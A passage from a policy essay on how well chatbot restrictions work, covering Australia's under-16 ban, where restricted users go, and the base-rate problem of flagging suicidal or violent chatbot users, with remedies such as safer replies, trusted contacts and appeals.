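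Other surveys also found that most under-16s kept their access. In a survey of 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15 by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, more than 60 per cent of those who had held accounts still had access to at least one (Fortune, 2026). Barnes and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents before and after the ban and found that more than 85 per cent of under-16s still used the restricted platforms.

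Barnes and colleagues also compared children just under 16 with those just over it, which should isolate the effect of the law. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from 92 points lower to 83 points higher. The comparison included only 87 people, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the law worked.

Compliance also fell over time. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds obeyed the ban four months after it began, and about 5 per cent two months later. Teenagers said they would leave only if two-thirds of their peers left first. According to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, half of the teenagers in the later survey had left at least one banned platform and then returned when they saw that most others were still there.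 Compliance also fell sharply among the 14- and 15-year-olds who answered both surveys, though there were only 93 of them.

Peer pressure should matter less for chatbots than for Instagram, because teenagers who leave a companion chatbot do not lose contact with friends. They might therefore be more likely to comply with a chatbot ban. But switching to another chatbot is also easier, because they do not have to persuade friends to move with them.

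The Age Verification Providers Association's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* argues that platforms barely introduced the checks, so nobody has properly tested the law. The association represents companies that sell age checks, but the regulator's figures support its argument. Stricter enforcement would probably reduce use further. Pornhub's closures show the likely limits, since people still spent 46 per cent of their previous time on the site after an almost complete block.

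### Where restricted chatbot users have gone

There is little direct evidence on chatbots. The eSafety Commissioner's Australian survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. Barnes and colleagues found that 23 to 40 per cent of adolescents, depending on age, said they had spent less time with AI companions since the ban, and 8 to 12 per cent said they had spent more. This is mildly reassuring, but most of these children had kept their social media, so they had little reason to look for a replacement.

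Character.AI's exclusion of minors from open-ended chat in November 2025 would be a better test, but there seem to be no published figures on where those users went. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's age enforcement as weak and reports anecdotally that young people still get access.

Reddit posts give some idea of how individuals react to restrictions. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 posts about AI companions that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user quit when asked to verify their age. Others felt that the restriction had taken away something that helped them cope. These posts can't show how common either reaction is, because people who quietly left or switched had little reason to write.

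The posts also suggest why attached users may find another chatbot a poor replacement. People valued a companion's memory of earlier conversations, and experienced deleted histories and model changes as the loss of a relationship. A new companion starts without that memory, so users may be less attached to it. But some users had saved prompts and copied their histories to restore a companion after a platform change, and they could presumably take these to a competitor.

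### Open models and small companion apps

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computer. No company can suspend a user of such a copy, check their age or review their conversations. An order like the one in *Doe v. OpenAI* could bind only the user. Changing the product for everyone would not solve this problem either, because people can modify a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

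Running a capable model at home takes some technical skill and a good computer, which probably rules out most children and many people in crisis. Small companion apps remove this obstacle, because a few developers can put a character and a payment page on top of an open model, and the user only has to visit a website. Such an app doesn't need the most capable model, since Replika's users were deeply attached to their companions by early 2023, when the technology was much weaker.

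Small developers also have less reason to obey a chatbot law. They have less reputation to protect and may be based abroad, as the owner of XVideos and XNXX is. Some laws require less of them, as California's does on audits. A restriction that covers only the largest chatbots could therefore move users from the companies with the most safety staff to companies with none.

Lawmakers could restrict access somewhere other than the site itself. Brown and colleagues discuss age checks built into the device, which would send a user's age to every site even if the user had a VPN. This would make evasion harder but would not stop people from switching to sites that ignore the signal. App stores and payment companies could refuse to deal with apps that break the rules, which would probably hurt small commercial apps more than a lawsuit would. Neither measure would affect models people have already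 downloaded.

Casual users will probably give up looking for an unsupervised chatbot first, while someone who believes a chatbot has confirmed their great discovery, or who regards it as a partner, has a strong reason to keep looking. A restriction could therefore reduce total use by, for example, a tenth but reduce serious harm by much less.

This is a good argument for giving users a safer version of a product rather than excluding them. In the formula, the company then supplies the substitute. A teenager who keeps ChatGPT with extra safeguards has less reason to look for an app without any, though a version that is too limited could have the same effect as a ban.

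### The case for an imperfect restriction

A restriction can help even if many people evade it. Australia's ban cut the number of children with accounts by about a fifth in three months, although platforms had hardly begun to enforce it. The American closures cut total viewing on the leading sites by about a tenth, even though half of that viewing was on sites that ignored the laws. If a company closes 1,000 dangerous accounts and 800 of the users find a way back, the other 200 may still be better off.

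Small obstacles can also have more effect than one would expect. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who left Character.AI because of its new content filters, including one who wrote that "it got too irritating and I ended up quitting". The filters did not prevent anyone from using the service, and more permissive chatbots were available. Others left after they began spending more time with other people, which is probably the best outcome a restriction could have.

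Young children are the most likely to be deterred, because they have less money, less technical knowledge and less privacy from their parents. The Australian figures don't yet confirm this. Barnes and colleagues found that daily social media use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, from 51 to 49 per cent, but fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds. Still, it may be easier to keep children from opening an account than to get them to give one up, and the benefits to children who are now too young for social media will take years to appear.

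An imperfect ban may also change what seems normal. The share of Australian children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent. This could make it easier for families to say no to social media. The later fall in compliance suggests that such changes don't last when children can see their friends still using the platforms.

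For people in crisis, interrupting access to a chatbot could help if the chatbot is encouraging them to die, much as a delay in buying a gun does, but it could be dangerous if the chatbot is keeping them calm until morning. Possibly neither the user nor the company knows which is happening.

The argument is stronger when the user is harming somebody else. The man in *Doe v. OpenAI* could have gone to another chatbot, but he would have had to start again, and a different model might have refused to write psychological reports about his former partner. Even a few weeks' disruption could have helped her, though it would have helped little if he had made more threats by phone instead.

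Researchers could soon measure switching between chatbots directly. From January 2027, under state law, adults in New York who have not proved their age will get the version of a chatbot designed for minors. A browsing panel like the one Brown and colleagues used could compare how much time adults in New York and in states without such a law spend on the major chatbots and on small companion apps. To show how many proved their age, accepted the limited version or went elsewhere, the panel would also have to record what happened within each site. It would still miss minors and anyone running a model on their own computer.

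## Flagging users as dangerous: errors and the fear of disclosure

A company that wants to restrict dangerous users must first identify them, but suicidal and violent users are so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are neither. These errors matter little if the company only shows flagged users a helpline number, but a great deal if it closes their accounts. People who expect to lose their accounts may also stop telling the chatbot how they feel.

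### How companies look for users at risk

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations and sorts them into categories. Anthropic runs one on Claude.ai that flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction about suicide or self-harm. A banner then appears with helplines and other ways to reach a person.

Companies that want to do more than show a banner usually add human reviewers, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. Reviewers are scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages. One woman in the story felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, so users lose some privacy even when reviewers clear them.

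### How accurate the detectors are

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags.

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter built by their employer, the health-technology company Verily, on 1,800 messages written by language models. Half of the messages described a crisis. The filter caught 99.0 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the others, which were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results and so were easy to tell from a crisis. On 794 messages written by people, from a collection on suicide and self-harm published by Nvidia, the false-alarm rate rose to 14.1 per cent.

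Nelson and colleagues also tested the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to developers, which may differ from the system inside ChatGPT. It caught only 41.9 per cent of the simulated crises, with almost no false alarms. On the Nvidia messages, it caught 88.2 per cent and wrongly flagged 10.1 per cent.

The best test on real conversations comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. For *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without knowing how the company's AI judge had classified them. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, plus five others, so six of its eleven flags were right. With so few true cases, the share of such conversations it catches could be as low as 54 per cent.

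### Why most flags are wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. In every million users, a detector that caught 90 per cent of these people and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would find 1,350 true cases and wrongly flag 9,985 other people. Only about 12 per cent of the people it flagged would be true cases.

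The table applies the same sum to the published accuracy figures, treating each as a rate per user per week.

| Detector and test | True cases caught | False-alarm rate | True flags per million users | False flags per million users | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Verily filter, simulated messages | 99.0% | 0.8% | 1,485 | 7,988 | 16% |
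| Verily filter, Nvidia messages | 98.2% | 14.1% | 1,473 | 140,789 | 1% |
| OpenAI moderation tool, simulated messages | 41.9% | 0.1% | 629 | 999 | 39% |
| OpenAI moderation tool, Nvidia messages | 88.2% | 10.1% | 1,323 | 100,849 | 1% |
| Ash's AI judge, real conversations | 100% | 0.8% | 1,500 | 7,988 | 16% |

The share of flags that are correct depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on sensitivity. If the illustrative detector caught every true case instead of 90 per cent, that share would rise only from 12 to 13 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of other users instead of 1 per cent, the share would rise to 57 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would fall below 3 per cent.

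It is hard to say which row is closest to real life. Most people use ChatGPT for things like work and homework, which a detector should rarely mistake for a crisis, so the true error rate could be well below 1 per cent. But the tests measured errors per message or per conversation, and people send many messages. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of messages at random, it would flag about 5 per cent of people who sent 50 messages in a week.

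Errors also add up over time. If a system wrongly flagged a random 1 per cent of users each week, 41 per cent would have at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives, who have good reasons to write about suicide.

The 0.15 per cent figure is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially, and it covers only explicit signs. If the true figure were 0.3 per cent, the share of the illustrative detector's flags that are correct would rise to 21 per cent, but there would still be about four wrong flags for every right one.

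### Even a correct flag rarely predicts a death

A true case in these figures is someone whose messages contain signs of suicidal planning or intent, and most such people do not die by suicide. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that three or four in every 100 people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years (quoted in Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026, *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI). Among red-flag respondents in the four-state study, about one in 100 died by suicide. Applied to the 1,350 true cases, these rates imply between about 14 and 47 deaths over two years. The detector would have flagged roughly 240 to 840 people for each death.

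Human reviewers can remove some of the errors, for example by recognizing that a conversation is a short story. Clinicians also largely agree about what a text contains. Two clinicians gave the same answer on 332 of 343 Ash conversations. But reviewers can't tell which suicidal users will die, and Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians did only slightly better than chance at detecting crises.

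Reviewing the flags would also take a large staff. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. At that scale, the illustrative detector would flag about 10.2 million people a week. If each flag took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 42,500 full-time reviewers. A company with a small team has to set the threshold much higher, and will miss many people as a result.

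Planned violence is even harder to flag accurately because it is much rarer. If ten users in every million were planning an attack, the same detector would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 10,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would still leave about 100 false flags for nine true ones.

### What a red-flag petition adds

A red-flag case starts with someone who already knows the respondent, or with police who have dealt with them, and a judge then tests the evidence. The judge considers only people whom someone was worried enough to take to court, while a chatbot company screens all its users.

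That difference matters more than the quality of the detector. Suppose a company ran the illustrative detector only on accounts that another person had reported, and one in five of those users was truly at risk. About 96 per cent of its flags would be correct. Companies could get some of this benefit by looking closely at accounts that other people report. Jane Doe's report about her stalker was an opportunity to do so. Anthropic has a procedure for concerns raised by users or third parties, in which staff assess how specific and imminent the suicide risk is.

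Reports from other people can also be wrong, because an abusive former partner could report a victim as easily as a victim could report an abuser. Judges refuse some red-flag petitions after hearing both sides. A company that acts on a report should at least check it against the user's chats, and should not tell the person who made the report what the chats contain.

### Laws that require detection and laws that restrict it

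Nearly a dozen states have laws requiring companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help, according to Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum. Several of the laws require "evidence-based methods" without defining them, and none sets a threshold for ending a conversation. In California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington, both individuals and the state can sue companies.

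By contrast, health privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut heavily restrict what companies may do with health information they have inferred. A conclusion that a user is suicidal is health information even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis. But Oregon's chatbot law covers self-harm "intent", which companies often have to infer from indirect signs. Emerging laws such as Vermont's would let people withdraw consent to the use of sensitive data, so the data for training detectors could leave out many of the people the detectors are meant to help.

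The conflict is probably manageable for a crisis banner, because the company doesn't have to store its inference about the user or show it to anyone. Noticing that a user has got worse over several weeks requires keeping sensitive records, and so does checking later whether a flag was right. A more intrusive response therefore needs both better evidence and more stored data.

One solution is to exempt safety work from limits on profiling. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill that EPIC wrote with two other groups, would limit profiling of users but does not count the processing of chat logs for "user safety" as profiling. The bill doesn't define user safety, so a company could interpret the exemption very broadly. A better version would define the term, say how long a company may keep a flag, and bar it from using flags for anything else.

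The bill would also stop governments from compelling access to chat logs without a wiretap warrant. That would reassure some users, but it would not stop a company from volunteering a tip to the police.

Most of the laws require companies to publish or file counts of crisis referrals, but these counts will not easily show whether detection works. A low count could mean that few users are suicidal or that the detector is poor. Hanson describes tests in which chatbots missed vague or passive expressions of suicidal thinking. One chatbot treated a user's remark about wondering about death lately as a philosophical question and gave no crisis information.

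### What a suspended user can do

A red-flag respondent gets a court hearing, while a suspended chatbot user generally has only the appeal that the company chooses to offer. Anthropic's transparency hub links to a page on warnings and appeals. OpenAI also takes appeals, though its sudden reversal in *Doe v. OpenAI* shows how unpredictable the outcome can be.

New York's rules give adults a right to appeal when an age check wrongly refuses them, but the state's chatbot law gives no similar right to adults whom a company wrongly labels dangerous and suspends, which is more serious than failing an age check.

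In a fair appeal, the company would tell users which rule they had broken, let them explain, and have someone other than the first reviewer decide. Companies will object that explaining a flag teaches dangerous users how to avoid the next one. That is a reason to withhold the details of detection, but companies could still tell users in general terms why they were flagged.

An appeals process can't make up for suspending people on automated flags alone. At ChatGPT's scale, the illustrative detector would wrongly flag about nine million people a week. If OpenAI suspended them all and one in 20 appealed, it would have to decide about 450,000 appeals every week.

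### Whether people would hide suicidal thoughts

Some people tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought job hunting was the cause. She later died. A single case can't show how often people confide only in a chatbot, or what would have saved her.

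Saltz and Leibowicz explain why people hold back from seeking help or speaking openly elsewhere. Cost, waiting lists and stigma keep many people from seeking treatment. Many also hide suicidal thoughts to avoid involuntary hospitalisation, and some avoid helplines because staff may call the police when they judge the danger imminent. Fear of the police can be reasonable for members of minority groups at higher risk of police violence. A chatbot seems to offer privacy without judgement.

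This evidence is indirect. It comes from clinical research and from consultations with clinicians, AI companies and people who have been suicidal, and does not measure why people confide in ChatGPT. None of it tests whether people would hide suicidal thoughts if they could lose their account for mentioning them. They probably would to some extent, because the prospect of losing a confidant is also a deterrent and hiding something from software is easy. Gun owners may avoid psychiatrists for a similar reason.

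Concealment would also make the detector worse. If 30 per cent of the true cases stopped saying anything explicit, the illustrative detector would catch 945 people per million instead of 1,350, while wrongly flagging as many others as before. The share of its flags that were correct would fall from 12 to about 9 per cent. Those who went quiet would also lose the crisis information and safer replies that an honest message would have triggered.

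OpenAI has tried to limit the fear of disclosure. It said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But many users won't know this, and news of its referrals over threats to others may lead them to assume that it refers self-harm cases too.

Researchers could measure the effect on disclosure by telling randomly assigned groups that a chatbot would respond to suicidal messages with a helpline, a notice to a friend or a suspension, and then comparing what each group was willing to disclose. Companies have better data and could check whether explicit messages about suicide became rarer after a publicised change of policy. They would have to use the same detection method throughout, because OpenAI says its own measurements may not be comparable over time.

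### Responses short of a suspension

With 9,985 false flags for every 1,350 true ones, a response does more good than harm only if it helps each person correctly flagged more than seven times as much as it hurts each person wrongly flagged. A banner easily meets that standard, because a novelist who is shown one unnecessarily is only irritated for a second. A suspension would have to help people at risk a great deal to meet it, and nobody has shown that suspensions help them at all.

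#### Safer replies

Changing how the chatbot replies also has the advantage of not depending on a separate detector. In the Ash study, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the product's safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had given crisis information in 77 of them.

General chatbots have improved, at least in their makers' tests. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages showing clear risk. In longer conversations it did so in 86 per cent of scenarios, up from 56 per cent for Opus 4.1. Outside testers at Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and kept to its position when they challenged it. Clinicians working with OpenAI judged that a version of GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide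 and self-harm. But across OpenAI's mental health tests, the clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about which answers were desirable. None of these tests measured what happened to users afterwards.

Making a chatbot's replies safer should not cut the conversation short. Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested an openly published model, OLMo-2-32b, with 43 therapists and trainees. The model became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk built up, which is the opposite of good clinical practice and could leave a person feeling abandoned. Giving only a helpline number also has limits, because some people are afraid to call. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on depressed and anxious adolescents in which a direct introduction to the next carer worked significantly better than an electronic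 referral. No chatbot they examined could make such an introduction.

#### Matching the response to the severity

A company could show a helpline to someone who feels hopeless and do much more for someone with a suicide plan. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether software can tell the difference, using 516 suicide-forum posts that a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of severity. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.860, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones. When it had to tell all four levels apart, it scored only 0.395, mainly because it put too many posts in the most severe category.

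Giving a language model the psychiatrist's definition of each level raised that score to 0.562. This is a large improvement, but the model is still too unreliable to decide who gets an emergency visit. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the scores don't measure how well these tools find suicidal users among everyone else. Until grading improves, companies should rely mostly on responses that do little harm when the grade is wrong.

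#### A trusted contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that is the most promising step between showing users a banner and banning them.

1. An adult user names another adult, who must accept within a week.
2. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start the conversation themselves.
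3. Trained reviewers look at the case, aiming to do so in under an hour.
4. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It includes no chat details or transcript.

The user agrees in advance, can remove the contact at any time and is the first to hear that a notice may be sent, so they have less reason to hide. A false alarm usually leads to an awkward phone call, while a correct one reaches someone who knows the user and can judge the danger far better than a reviewer, as a relative can in a red-flag case.

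The feature's weakness is that few people may use it. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, also reports that setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis. OpenAI could ask every adult to name a contact when opening an account, while they are well. People with nobody to name would still miss out, and they may be the most at risk. The alerts also have to work. Chakarian (2026), in the Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reports on tests in which the similar system for teenagers did not work.

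#### When to suspend

Suspension makes more sense when a user threatens or harasses someone else, because the company then has to weigh the victim's safety as well as the user's loss. False flags are still a problem, so a person should read the chats before the company closes an account, or immediately afterwards if the threat is urgent. An urgent suspension could lapse after two days unless a reviewer confirmed it, much as an ex parte gun order expires unless a judge extends it after a hearing.
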